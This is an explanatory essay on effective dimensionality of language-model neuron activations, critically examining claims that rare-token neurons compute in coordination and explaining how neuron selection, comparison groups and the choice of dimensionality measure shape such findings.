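# Effective dimensionality of neuron activations as a measure of coordinated computation in language models

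## Neurons, correlated activity and the question of modules

Effective dimensionality estimates how many independent directions the joint activity of a group of neurons fills. Fifty neurons fill fifty directions if they vary independently and equally strongly, but only one if they all follow the same signal. Neuroscientists use such estimates on recordings of brain cells. Tens of millions of neurons in the motor cortex control at most hundreds of muscles, so much of their activity has to vary together. In *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings*, Altan, Solla and colleagues (2021) treat dimensionality as the number of degrees of freedom needed to describe this activity with little loss of information.

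In 2025 Jing Liu, of the École normale supérieure in Paris, and co-authors applied the idea to language models. They identified a small set of artificial neurons that had an unusually strong effect on how the model predicts rare words. The set had a lower effective dimensionality than randomly drawn neurons, and they concluded that its members compute in coordination without forming a separate module. Whether that conclusion follows depends a good deal on what a neuron in a language model is and how the activations of two neurons can become correlated.

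### The layer and its neurons

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position computes a probability for every token that might come next. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each position has a vector of numbers called the residual stream, which runs through the network. Attention heads carry information between positions, while multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs, or feed-forward layers) work on each position separately. Each head and MLP takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

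For an input vector $x$, the MLP layer first computes a vector of activations $a$ and then, from $a$, its output:

$$a = \phi(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,a + b_{\text{out}}.$$

The matrices $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ and the biases $b_{\text{in}}$ and $b_{\text{out}}$ hold numbers that the model learned in training. The function $\phi$, typically one called GELU, leaves large positive values nearly unchanged and pushes large negative ones to about zero. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, define a neuron as one entry of the vector $a$. A neuron in this sense is one number per token, taken after the nonlinearity. Neuron $i$ has the activation

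$$a_i = \phi(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th row of $W_{\text{in}}$. If $u_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{out}}$, the layer's output is the sum of all the terms $a_i u_i$, plus the bias. Each neuron thus adds its own fixed output vector, scaled by its activation. Liu and her co-authors study the final MLP layer, whose output leads directly to the unembedding matrix, the table of weights that turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

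Anyone who wants to measure joint activity starts from an activation matrix, with one row per token and one column per neuron. Fifty neurons recorded on 25,000 tokens give a table of 25,000 rows and 50 columns. (Neuroscience papers often print the table the other way round, with a row for each neuron.)

Using neurons as the columns is open to question. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note that single neurons tend to be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated features, and doubt that a network divides naturally into neurons. More recent evidence is more favorable to using them. Researchers train a transcoder, a substitute network, to imitate an MLP layer using mostly silent units, which they hope will be easier to interpret. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) identifies transcoder units that closely copy single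 neurons. The neuron's activation alone predicts when its copy fires with a median score of at least 0.977, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Neurons therefore remain usable units, though a polysemantic neuron may well be correlated with one group for one of its features and with a different group for another.

### Three neurons in a plane

Take three neurons, A, B and C, and record them on four tokens. A and B happen to be identical.

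| Token | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each row is a point in a space with three axes, one for each neuron. This picture is standard in neuroscience, and De and Chaudhuri (2023) use it for recorded brain cells in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*. All four points lie in the plane where A equals B, so the activity of the three neurons varies in only two dimensions.

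The covariance matrix brings this out without a drawing. The variance of a neuron is its average squared distance from its own mean, and here it is 1 for all three. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their distances from their means: 1 for A and B, which rise and fall together, and 0 for A and C. (Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so that it always falls between −1 and 1.) With the variances on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere, the matrix is

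$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the cloud of points spreads most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. These directions, the principal components, are the eigenvectors of $C$, and the variance along each is its eigenvalue. In the example, the first component points along neurons A and B equally and has eigenvalue 2. The second is neuron C alone, with eigenvalue 1. The third is the difference between A and B, which never varies, so its eigenvalue is 0. The eigenvalues add up to 3, the total variance of the three neurons.

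Real neurons are never exact copies. If B is A plus a little independent noise of variance 0.1, the eigenvalues become roughly 2.05, 1 and 0.05, and the plane becomes a thin slab. Counting all nonzero eigenvalues would now give three dimensions, even though nearly all the variance lies in two, so every measure of effective dimensionality needs some rule for discounting small eigenvalues.

Two more variations help with reading the rare-token papers. If B is high exactly when A is low, their covariance is −1 and the eigenvalues are again 2, 1 and 0, so opposition lowers the dimension as much as agreement does. If instead A and B are independent with equal variance and C is their sum, the points again lie in a plane, although no pair of neurons has a correlation above about 0.71. Eigenvalues reveal dependence spread over a whole group, which is the main reason to prefer them to a list of pairwise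 correlations.

Linear measures of dimensionality only detect flat structure. De and Chaudhuri prove that for several codes common in the brain, the number of principal components needed to explain a fixed share of the variance grows exponentially with the number of variables the neurons encode, because the activity patterns lie on a strongly curved surface. A group of neurons can therefore have tightly dependent activity and still have a high linear dimension.

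### Coordination without connections

In a brain, two neurons may be correlated because one excites the other. Williamson, Cowley and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models*, simulated a network in which 4,000 excitatory neurons formed 50 clusters of 80. The clusters were defined by their connections, with neurons more likely to connect within their cluster than outside it.

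Neurons in the same MLP layer are not connected to each other. The activation $a_i$ depends only on the input $x$ and the weights of neuron $i$, so fixing one neuron's activation at any value does not change the others in the layer on that token. This leaves two ways for neurons in one layer to be coordinated.

Neurons in the same layer can be correlated because they respond to shared features of their input. Before the nonlinearity, the covariance of neurons $i$ and $j$ is $w_i^{\top}\Sigma_x w_j$, where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are their input weight vectors and $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the layer's input. It can be large because the weight vectors point in similar directions, or because the neurons detect different features that tend to occur in the same texts. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) reports a strong negative relationship in layer 11, where one neuron almost never fires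 on the same token as any of seven others, with a mutual exclusivity of 93 to 98 per cent. The neuron cannot inhibit the other seven, as it might in a brain, so the pattern has to come from what each of them responds to. An untrained version of the model does not show this pattern, which indicates that it comes from the learned weights.

Neurons can also work together by adding to the same outputs. *Darkness Visible* (2026) examines seven "consensus" neurons, defined partly by output vectors that have a cosine similarity above 0.4 with the average direction of the layer's output. Neurons like these push the prediction the same way whenever they fire. An activation matrix doesn't contain output vectors, so effective dimensionality computed from activations measures coordination only on the input side. Two neurons could push the prediction in the same direction on different tokens and have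 uncorrelated activations, while two others could have perfectly correlated activations but contributions that cancel.

MLP neurons also have no physical positions. Their order is arbitrary, since swapping two rows of $W_{\text{in}}$, together with the matching biases and columns of $W_{\text{out}}$, doesn't change the function the layer computes. The rare-token papers nevertheless describe their neurons as "spatially distributed", a term they define using a graph of the neurons' activations. *Distributed Specialization* treats each neuron as a node and weights each link by the mutual information between two neurons' activations, which measures any statistical dependence, linear or not. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, uses ordinary correlation instead and drops links weaker than 0.1 in absolute value. A group counts as spatially distributed if its graph divides into communities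 no more clearly than the graph of a random group. "Coordinated" and "spatially distributed" therefore both describe statistical dependence among the same activations rather than location.

### Modular and distributed specialisation

Liu, Wang and Li set up their study as a contest between two hypotheses. The modular one takes its model from mixture-of-experts networks, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate sub-networks. They also compare it with a theory of human memory on which the hippocampus stores rare episodes quickly while the neocortex learns regularities slowly. The distributed hypothesis goes back to the parallel distributed processing school of the 1980s, and on this view specialisation arises from differences among the parameters of one shared network. The authors draw these predictions:

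| | Modular | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised neurons | Clustered | Coordinated but scattered |
| Access through attention | Dedicated pathways | The standard mechanisms |
| Activation patterns | Discrete | Graded and dependent on context |
| Joint activity | Largely independent within localised groups | Aligned, so lower effective dimensionality than random neurons |

The last row is hard to accept as it stands. A module in the usual sense is a subset of neurons tied more closely to one another than to the rest, and such ties should lower the effective dimensionality of a group rather than leave it unchanged. For example, fifty neurons in 25 identical pairs vary along only 25 directions, yet they form 25 distinct modules. Williamson and colleagues make a related comparison, in which a single influence common to a whole population gives a shared dimensionality of one, while separate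 influences on separate pairs give roughly half the number of neurons. Both kinds of organisation reduce the dimensionality, so a reduction can't be used to tell them apart, and the case against modules has to rest on the graph and on attention.

In *No Clustering, No Routing*, Liu removed attention heads and measured how far the activations of the rare-token neurons fell. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, removing the most influential head reduced them by 7.8 per cent, removing a random head by 7.1 per cent, and removing all the heads in a layer by 42.1 per cent. This counts against a single dedicated pathway, but it is weaker evidence against several redundant ones, since the remaining heads may make up for a missing one. Liu concedes that ablation can overlook such redundancy.

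### The claim and its three questions

*Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), the first paper of the series, described the rare-token neurons as a coordinated subnetwork. A NeurIPS conference abstract from later that year, which shares the main title *Distributed Specialization* with the longer paper, put the claim more briefly, reporting that the neurons show "structured co-activation and reduced effective dimensionality, revealing coordinated computation without topological modularity".

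That sentence makes three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The first is that the reduction is real. The differences are moderate. In Pythia-1.4B, the effective dimensionality of the rare-token group was 0.74 times its number of neurons, compared with 0.89 for random neurons. The ratio would be far lower if the group followed only a few signals. A gap of this size could reflect correlations among the neurons, but it could also come from a few neurons with much larger variance than the rest, or from an unsuitable comparison group.

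The abstract's evidence against modules is that modularity scores are close to those of random groups, but the scores in the longer paper are 1.5 to 2.5 times those of random groups. Even without this conflict, failing to find communities in one kind of graph would be modest evidence that none exist.

The hardest question is whether correlated neurons compute anything jointly. Researchers measure coordination as statistical dependence between activations, which can arise without joint computation. For example, if one neuron raises the score of French articles and another raises the score of French place names, both will be active on French text and therefore correlated, but each may function independently of the other. Liu calls the findings of *No Clustering, No Routing* correlational and leaves causal tests to future work.

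Bayat Makou and colleagues give a further reason for caution. They extracted 75 circuits (sparse sets of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that suffice for a task) from five Pythia models, using copying tasks with tokens of different frequency. The circuits for rare and common tokens differed in structure but were largely interchangeable in use, and they found no reliable evidence that the models process the frequency bands by different computations. Repeated extractions within a single frequency band also gave circuits of different structure, so a structural difference between rare and common tokens does not establish that the model processes them differently. Their method treats each MLP block as a whole, so it cannot rule out specialised neurons inside one.

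## Choosing the neurons and the comparison groups

The rare-token studies compare random neurons with the neurons whose removal most changes the loss on rare tokens. How either group is chosen can by itself create a difference in dimensionality.

### Mean ablation

The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The loss is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows as the probability falls.

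Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation $a_i$ with its average $\bar a_i$. Let $h$ be the residual stream after the last layer and $u_i$ the neuron's output vector. Ablating neuron $i$ turns $h$ into

$$h^{(i)} = h + (\bar a_i - a_i)\,u_i.$$

No later layer reacts to the change, so researchers can run the text through the model once and then repeat only the final normalisation and the unembedding for each neuron. The influence of the neuron is the average size of the change in loss:

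$$\Delta\text{loss}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,\mathcal{L}(h) - \mathcal{L}(h^{(i)})\,\bigr|.$$

The method comes from *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* by Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), who studied how models adjust their confidence. They ablated final-layer neurons on 25,600 tokens of C4, a public corpus of web text, and described two kinds. Entropy neurons write large vectors in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. This increases the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation shrinks everything in it, which makes the prediction less confident. Token frequency neurons move the prediction towards or away from the token frequencies in the training text. Liu and colleagues applied the same ablation formula to rare tokens.

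The score measures how much a neuron affects the loss, whether it helps or harms. Because of the absolute value, a neuron that improves half the predictions and harms the other half equally gets a high score, although removing it leaves the average loss unchanged. In *No Clustering, No Routing*, Liu writes the formula without the average, as the absolute difference between two losses. If those losses are themselves averages over tokens, gains and harms cancel before the absolute value is taken, and the ranking can change. A replication should take the absolute value for each token before averaging.

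The average $\bar a_i$ also depends on the text. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 before every rare token and 0 elsewhere. Its average over ordinary text is near 0, so ablation removes nearly all of its contribution to rare tokens. If the average were taken over rare tokens alone, it would be 2 and ablation would change nothing there. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) studies language-specific neurons and uses each neuron's average over the languages it is not specific to. The equivalent here would be an average over common tokens.

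### Plateau, power law and rapid decay

The next step is to sort the neurons by influence and plot the logarithm of influence against the logarithm of rank. A straight line on such a plot is a power law,

$$\log \Delta\text{loss}(r) \approx -\kappa \log r + \beta,$$

where $r$ is the rank and $\kappa$ the steepness. For rare tokens, Liu and colleagues found three regimes. The middle ranks follow the line. The lowest ranks fall away much faster, and the highest lie above it, in what the authors call the plateau. The height above the line is

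$$\delta(r) = \log \Delta\text{loss}(r) - (-\kappa \log r + \beta).$$

In Pythia-410M, the plateau contains 1.7 per cent of the neurons, the power-law regime about 11 per cent and the rapid decay 87.4 per cent. The final layer has 4,096 neurons, so the plateau contains about 70. The plateau is absent early in training, when $\delta$ is close to zero at the top ranks, and grows as training proceeds, so sorting alone doesn't produce it.

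Despite its name, the plateau is reportedly about as steep as the power-law regime, only higher. A change of slope therefore can't mark where it ends, and its extent depends on the line that researchers fit to the middle ranks and extend to the top ones. Liu describes a plateau among the top 15 to 20 neurons, with $\delta$ above 0.5. With natural logarithms, that means an influence more than 1.65 times the predicted one. Suppose the line is exactly right at rank 200 but its slope $\kappa$ is off by 0.12, the uncertainty Liu gives for common tokens. Its prediction at rank 5 is then off by 0.44, nearly all of the 0.5 margin. A study that selects neurons this way should state the ranks used for the fit and show how the selected group changes when those ranks change.

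Common tokens gave a power law without a plateau in both the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Liu reports a slope of 1.84 and deviations below 0.1 for 95 per cent of neurons. In a layer of 4,096, the remaining 5 per cent is about 200 neurons, ten times as many as in the plateau Liu describes, so the 95 per cent figure is weak evidence that common tokens have no plateau. The deviations of the top 20 neurons would be better evidence. Even a perfectly straight line would not show that rare-token neurons are inactive on common tokens, because the same neurons could rank highest for both kinds of token and rise above the line only for rare ones.

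### What counts as rare

The three papers of 2025 select their tokens and neurons differently.

| | *Emergent Specialization* (May) | *No Clustering, No Routing* (August) | *Distributed Specialization* (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | Below the 50th percentile of frequency; correctly spelled English words only | Below the 50th percentile | Below the 15th percentile, after dropping the very rarest |
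| Plateau | 1.7% of neurons in Pythia-410M | Top 15 to 20 neurons | About 1% of neurons |
| Text | 25,088 tokens from C4 | 25,088 tokens from C4 | 25,088 tokens from C4 |

A token at the 30th percentile is rare in the May and August papers and common in the September one. The August paper also uses a second definition in its appendix, where a token is rare if it appears fewer than 100 times in OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, and common if it appears more than 10,000 times. Unlike a split at the median, this leaves a wide gap between the groups. The appendix also pairs each rare token with a common one of similar length, the same part of speech and a similar position in the sentence. This matching makes it the better design for comparing rare and common tokens, which differ in much besides frequency.

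The choice of token filter also matters. The May paper's spelling check removes malformed tokens, along with most word fragments and foreign words. In September, Liu and colleagues instead looked for an "elbow" in the frequency curve and dropped all tokens below it, partly because those tokens behaved inconsistently in their experiments. Dropping tokens for that reason makes the remaining data look more orderly, although they report that the patterns remained qualitatively stable at several other percentile thresholds.

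"Percentile" can refer to vocabulary entries or to running text, and the two give very different token counts. If a token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law), the rarer half of a 50,000-entry vocabulary makes up about 6 per cent of ordinary running text, or roughly 1,500 tokens in a sample of 25,088. The rarest 15 per cent of entries would make up about 360 tokens, and fewer after the cut at the elbow. An average over a few hundred tokens is noisy, and ranking thousands of neurons by such averages tends to put neurons with overestimated averages at the top. Repeating the ranking on a second sample and reporting how many neurons appear in both top groups would show how serious this problem is.

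The measured neurons also don't have to be the same as those in the plateau. To compute activation correlations, the May paper used a "boosting" group of 50 neurons that raise the probability of rare tokens and a "suppressing" group of 50 that lower it. The two groups total 100 neurons, about 30 more than the plateau contains in Pythia-410M.

### How the ranking shapes the group

For small changes, the effect of an ablation on one token is approximately the distance that the activation moves times the sensitivity of the loss to that movement. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$, then

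$$\Delta\text{loss}(i) \approx \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|a_i - \bar a_i|\;|g \cdot u_i|\,\bigr].$$

A neuron that typically deviates from its mean by 2 units, with a sensitivity of 0.1 per unit, scores 0.2. A neuron that deviates by 0.2 units with a sensitivity of 0.5 scores only 0.1, even though it has five times the effect per unit of activation. The ranking therefore tends to favour neurons whose activations vary widely, and the selected group may contain a few with very large variance. Unequal variances lower effective dimensionality even when the neurons are uncorrelated. However, a neuron with a narrow range of activation can still rank high if its output vector is long, so researchers have to check the variances of the selected group rather than assume that they are high.

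The language-neuron study shows the same problem with a different score. It tested several measures of how far a neuron's activations differ between languages. Two of these, the Wasserstein-1 distance and the energy distance, grow with the scale of the activations, and they ranked the neurons with the largest variance first. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the top 2,972 neurons by Wasserstein distance raised the loss on the target language by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.20 for the same number of neurons chosen by a measure that ignores scale, so the high-variance neurons had displaced better candidates.

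The gradient introduces its own bias. For cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the output scores is the predicted distribution minus the one-hot vector for the correct token. It is close to zero when the model gives the correct token a probability near 1, and large when that probability is small. Rare tokens are often badly predicted, so nearly any neuron matters more for them, and neurons that regulate confidence should matter a great deal. In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues found an entropy neuron that slightly raises the loss on correct predictions and keeps it from rising sharply when the model is confidently wrong. Such a neuron could rank high for rare tokens even if its function is unrelated to rarity. Repeating the ablation with the scale of the final normalisation held fixed would identify it, because an entropy neuron then loses much of its effect (about 80 per cent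 in GPT-2 Small, though only 30 to 40 per cent in Pythia).

Selecting neurons can even create correlations between them. Liu and colleagues found the coordination in their May paper remarkable because they had chosen each neuron for its individual effect, without looking at correlations. But a neuron gets a high score by departing from its mean on tokens where the gradient is large, and those tokens are the same for every neuron. Suppose they make up 2 per cent of the text, and two neurons each fire with activation 1 on only half of them, independently of one another. Their correlation is zero within that 2 per cent but 0.49 over the whole text. A group of neurons chosen one at a time can therefore look coordinated merely because its members respond to the same class of tokens.

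### What each comparison group rules out

The usual comparison is with random groups of neurons. Liu drew 100 random groups from the full population, each the same size as the group being studied, and Liu and colleagues also matched on size. A random group shows what the measure gives for that many neurons in that layer. This rules out the possibility that any 50 neurons would have given the same result, which could happen because the measure depends on group size.

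Ablating random units as a control can overturn a finding. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) compares ablating units linked to syntax with ablating random ones, over five random seeds. For hidden-state units, grammatical accuracy dropped by almost the same amount either way, so this test detected no special role for the targeted units. For attention and MLP neurons together, accuracy dropped by about 3 per cent with targeted ablation and by less than 1 per cent with random ablation.

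A random group differs from the selected one in many ways. If 87.4 per cent of a layer lies in the rapid-decay regime, a random group of 50 will contain about 44 neurons with almost no influence on rare tokens and perhaps one from the plateau. Comparing the selected group with it therefore mostly contrasts influential neurons with uninfluential ones. Other ablation studies have the same weakness. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling 5,228 neurons selected for grammar changed the grammatical category of the next word in 41.2 per cent of cases, compared with 3.6 per cent for random neurons. The random set was matched only on the number of neurons in each layer. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) likewise compares targeted damage to a model's weights with random damage of equal extent. Targeted damage to one set of attention weights cut the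 average length of answers from 27.4 to 2.9, while random damage left it at 27.3. The choice of control is unlikely to explain differences this large, but it could more easily explain the difference between dimension ratios of 0.74 and 0.89.

A stricter comparison matches each selected neuron with an unselected one from the same layer that has nearly the same variance and firing rate (the share of tokens on which it is active). The two groups then have nearly the same distribution of variances, so a reduction in effective dimensionality that comes only from unequal variances should appear in both. Firing rate needs matching too, because a neuron that fires strongly on one token in a thousand can have the same variance as one that is always mildly active, but the rarely active neuron's correlations depend on only a few dozen rows of the activation matrix. Matching can fail when the selected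 group already includes most of the layer's high-variance neurons, because no comparable ones remain. The study should therefore report the variances of both groups so that readers can judge the match.

To test whether low dimension is related to rare tokens, the researcher should compare the rare-token neurons with neurons that are equally influential on common tokens. To select these, the researcher repeats the ranking on common tokens and takes the same number from the top. If this group has an equally low dimension, then low dimension is a property of influential neurons in general. The two groups may share many neurons, in which case there is hardly a separate group of rare-token neurons to explain. None of the three papers measures the dimensionality of such a comparison group, and I would do that before drawing more random groups.

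A related check is to ablate the selected neurons and compare the damage on rare and common tokens. The language-neuron study makes a similar comparison between languages, using a selectivity score that divides the rise in loss on the target languages by the rise on the others. On rare tokens, this ratio would be inflated for every neuron because the gradients are larger, so a selected neuron's ratio has to be unusually high for its layer. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that their circuits were largely interchangeable only because they tested each one on every frequency band. They also included a control that sampled tokens according to their natural frequency. Both precautions apply directly to selecting neurons.

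### The text behind the activation matrix

Recording all text shows whether neurons respond to the same kind of passage, while recording only the positions that precede rare tokens shows whether they still vary together among those positions. In the example above, the two neurons have a correlation of 0.49 over all text and zero over the rare-token positions alone. A study should report both. The rows for a rare token must come from the position before it, since that is where the model predicts it.

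Some neurons vary together only in particular kinds of text. Stolfo and colleagues gave models 100-token passages, each followed by an exact repeat. During the repeat, average activation changed substantially in four of the six entropy neurons they tracked in GPT-2 Small, and four of six token frequency neurons in Pythia-410M became more active. A corpus full of menus, licences and other boilerplate could therefore make such neurons look more coordinated than varied prose would.

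Token frequencies should come from the model's own training data where possible. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. GPT-2's training data is not public, so Stolfo and colleagues estimated its token frequencies from 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, and the September rare-token paper uses the same corpus. Errors matter most for rare tokens, because a few documents can move a token across the threshold.

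The number of rows overstates the amount of evidence, because neighbouring tokens share a subject and a style. Stolfo and colleagues used sequences of 256 tokens. If the rare-token studies kept that length, their 25,088 tokens make exactly 98 sequences and cover at most 98 stretches of text. Because nearby tokens are related, the data for selecting neurons and the data for measuring their dimension should be split by document rather than by token. The language-neuron study chose its neurons on one Wikipedia snapshot and evaluated them on a separate Wikipedia split and a translation benchmark. Such a split prevents a chance pattern that got a neuron selected from also lowering the group's measured dimension.

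## Computing effective dimensionality

Once the neurons and text are chosen, the only real decision left in the calculation is how to condense a list of eigenvalues into a single number. This decision matters because the usual formulas can rank two groups of neurons in opposite orders.

### The procedure

For a group of $N$ neurons and a text of $T$ tokens:

1. Record every neuron's activation on every token, after the nonlinearity. This gives the activation matrix $A$, with $T$ rows and $N$ columns.
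2. Centre each neuron by subtracting its mean activation from its column. Call the centred matrix $X$.
3. Form the covariance matrix $C = X^{\top}X/(T-1)$.
4. Find the eigenvalues of $C$ and sort them, so that $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_N$.
5. Summarise the eigenvalues in one number.
6. Divide that number by $N$ to get the dimension ratio.

Without centring, independent neurons can appear to share a signal. For example, 80 independent neurons, each with variance 1 and mean 1, have a covariance matrix with 80 eigenvalues of 1. The same calculation without centring gives one eigenvalue of 81 and 79 eigenvalues of 1, so a single direction appears to hold about half of the variance. The means should also come from the rows being analysed. If a researcher keeps only the positions before rare tokens but subtracts means taken over all the text, the remaining offset can create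 a false shared direction in the same way.

Many programs return the singular values of $X$ instead of the eigenvalues of $C$. Each eigenvalue is a squared singular value divided by $T-1$. Forgetting to square the singular values makes the variance look more evenly spread than it is, which inflates the dimension. The divisor doesn't affect the dimension, because every measure below depends only on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues.

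For 50 or 100 neurons, an ordinary computer finds all the eigenvalues almost at once. With a whole layer it is tempting to compute only the largest ones. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *NerVE*, tested this shortcut on GPT-2 layers of 3,072 neurons. Approximations that kept 512 eigenvalues misstated the participation ratio of the activations by 54 to 95 per cent, while the full calculation took only about 14 seconds. (Their printed algorithm leaves out the centring step that their text describes, so anyone who copies it should add that step.)

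### Three ways to count directions

All three common measures start from each component's share of the total variance, $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$.

The threshold dimension is the smallest number of components whose shares add up to a set fraction $\tau$:

$$D_{\tau} = \min\Bigl\{d : \sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ge \tau\Bigr\}.$$

Liu and colleagues used this measure in September 2025, with $\tau = 0.95$. It counts each component inside the cutoff as one dimension, however large the component is, and ignores the rest. The result therefore depends mostly on how many small eigenvalues fit into the last 5 per cent of the variance. Even independent neurons with equal variances only reach a ratio of about 0.95, because 95 per cent of the components hold 95 per cent of the variance. The ratio of 0.89 for random neurons in Pythia-1.4B should therefore be compared with 0.95 rather than 1.

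The participation ratio has no cutoff:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i \lambda_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio equals $k$ if $k$ components share the variance equally and the rest have none. Because it squares each component's share of the variance, the largest components dominate it. A component with half of the variance adds 0.25 to the denominator, which keeps the participation ratio below 4 even in a group of a thousand neurons.

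The effective rank is based on the entropy of the shares:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr).$$

The effective rank also equals $k$ for $k$ equal components, but its logarithm gives small components more influence than the squaring in the participation ratio does. The effective rank is never lower than the participation ratio of the same data.

In the introductory example, neurons A and B were identical, and the eigenvalues for A, B and C were 2, 1 and 0. These give a threshold dimension of 2, a participation ratio of 1.80 and an effective rank of 1.89. Adding a little noise to B changed the eigenvalues to roughly 2.05, 1 and 0.05. The threshold dimension stays at 2 and the participation ratio rises slightly, to 1.84. The effective rank rises more, to 2.02, because it is sensitive even to the third direction, which has under 2 per cent of the variance.

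### What the participation ratio adds to a list of correlations

The participation ratio can be computed without any eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of $C$ add up to its trace, $\sum_i C_{ii}$, and their squares add up to the sum of all its squared entries, so

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i C_{ii}\bigr)^2}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}^2}.$$

Now suppose that every neuron has the same variance $\sigma^2$. The numerator is then $N^2\sigma^4$. In the denominator, the $N$ diagonal entries contribute $N\sigma^4$, and the $N(N-1)$ other entries contribute $\sigma^4$ times their squared correlations. With $\overline{r^2}$ for the mean squared correlation over all pairs, this gives

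$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,\overline{r^2}}.$$

Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*, derived the dimension when all pairs of neurons have the same correlation $\rho$, to explain recordings from the taste cortex of rats. They also approximated the dimension when correlations differ between pairs, and found that the square of the average correlation and the variance of the correlations both lower it.

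When neurons have equal variances, the participation ratio adds no information beyond their average squared correlation. A study that reports both a low participation ratio and high squared correlations for such neurons reports the same finding twice. Squaring also discards the sign of each correlation, so negatively correlated neurons count the same as positively correlated ones.

The participation ratio can therefore miss dependence that involves a whole group. Three neurons of equal variance whose correlations are all 0.58 have a participation ratio of 1.80, the same as A, B and C. But A, B and C lie in a plane, and the uniformly correlated neurons spread into all three directions. The threshold dimension is 2 for A, B and C and 3 for the uniformly correlated neurons.

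The dimension ratio also depends on group size. Mazzucato and colleagues point out that a uniform correlation of $\rho$ between neurons limits the participation ratio to $1/\rho^2$, however many neurons the group contains. At a correlation of 0.1, the limit is 100. A group of 50 neurons then has a dimension ratio of 0.67, and a group of 1,000 has a ratio of 0.09, although every pair is equally correlated. Dimension ratios based on the participation ratio are therefore comparable only between groups of equal size.

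The simple formula holds only when neurons have equal variances, which real neurons rarely do. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation makes the variances equal, but the formula then gives the dimensionality of the rescaled activations rather than the original ones. In *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2025) derive predictions of how such rescaling affects the dimension of a network's activity.

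### Eighty neurons, two answers

If 80 neurons each have variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the covariance matrix has one large eigenvalue, $1 + 79 \times 0.1 = 8.9$, for the signal that all the neurons share. The other 79 eigenvalues are each 0.9. The participation ratio is $80/(1 + 79 \times 0.01)$, or about 45, compared with 80 for independent neurons.

The threshold dimension is the number of components needed to account for 95 per cent of the total variance, or 76 out of 80. The first component contributes 8.9 and each further one 0.9, so the sum reaches 76 at the seventy-sixth component. Independent neurons also need 76 components, so the correlation leaves this measure unchanged, although it reduces the other measure by almost half.

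| Correlation of every pair | Largest eigenvalue | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Threshold dimension (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| 0.1 | 8.9 | 44.7 | 68.9 | 76 |
| 0.3 | 24.7 | 9.9 | 38.0 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 40.5 | 3.9 | 17.3 | 72 |
| 0.81 | 65.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 59 |

The threshold dimension hardly moves because a shared signal enlarges one component and shrinks all the others equally. Each small component has a variance of $1-\rho$, and the discarded ones may hold at most $0.05N$ between them. Apart from rounding, the ratio is therefore

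$$\frac{D_{0.95}}{N} \approx 1 - \frac{0.05}{1-\rho}.$$

Every pair of neurons would need a correlation of about 0.81 to bring this ratio down to 0.74, the value for the rare-token neurons in Pythia-1.4B. A correlation of only 0.07 would bring the participation ratio of 80 neurons down to the same fraction. Even the random groups, whose ratio is 0.89, would need a uniform correlation of about 0.55, which is implausible for neurons drawn at random. Weak correlation spread evenly over a group is therefore a poor explanation for any of these ratios.

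The threshold dimension drops when many directions have almost no variance. Suppose 20 of the 80 neurons are exact copies of 20 others, and the neurons are otherwise independent. Then 20 eigenvalues are 2, 40 are 1 and 20 are 0. The threshold dimension is 56, a ratio of 0.70, although the average correlation over all pairs is only 0.006. Unequal variances can also lower the threshold dimension.

The group with copies has a higher participation ratio than the uniformly correlated group (53 against 45) but a much lower threshold dimension (56 against 76). A statement that one group has "lower effective dimensionality" than another is therefore incomplete unless the measure is specified.

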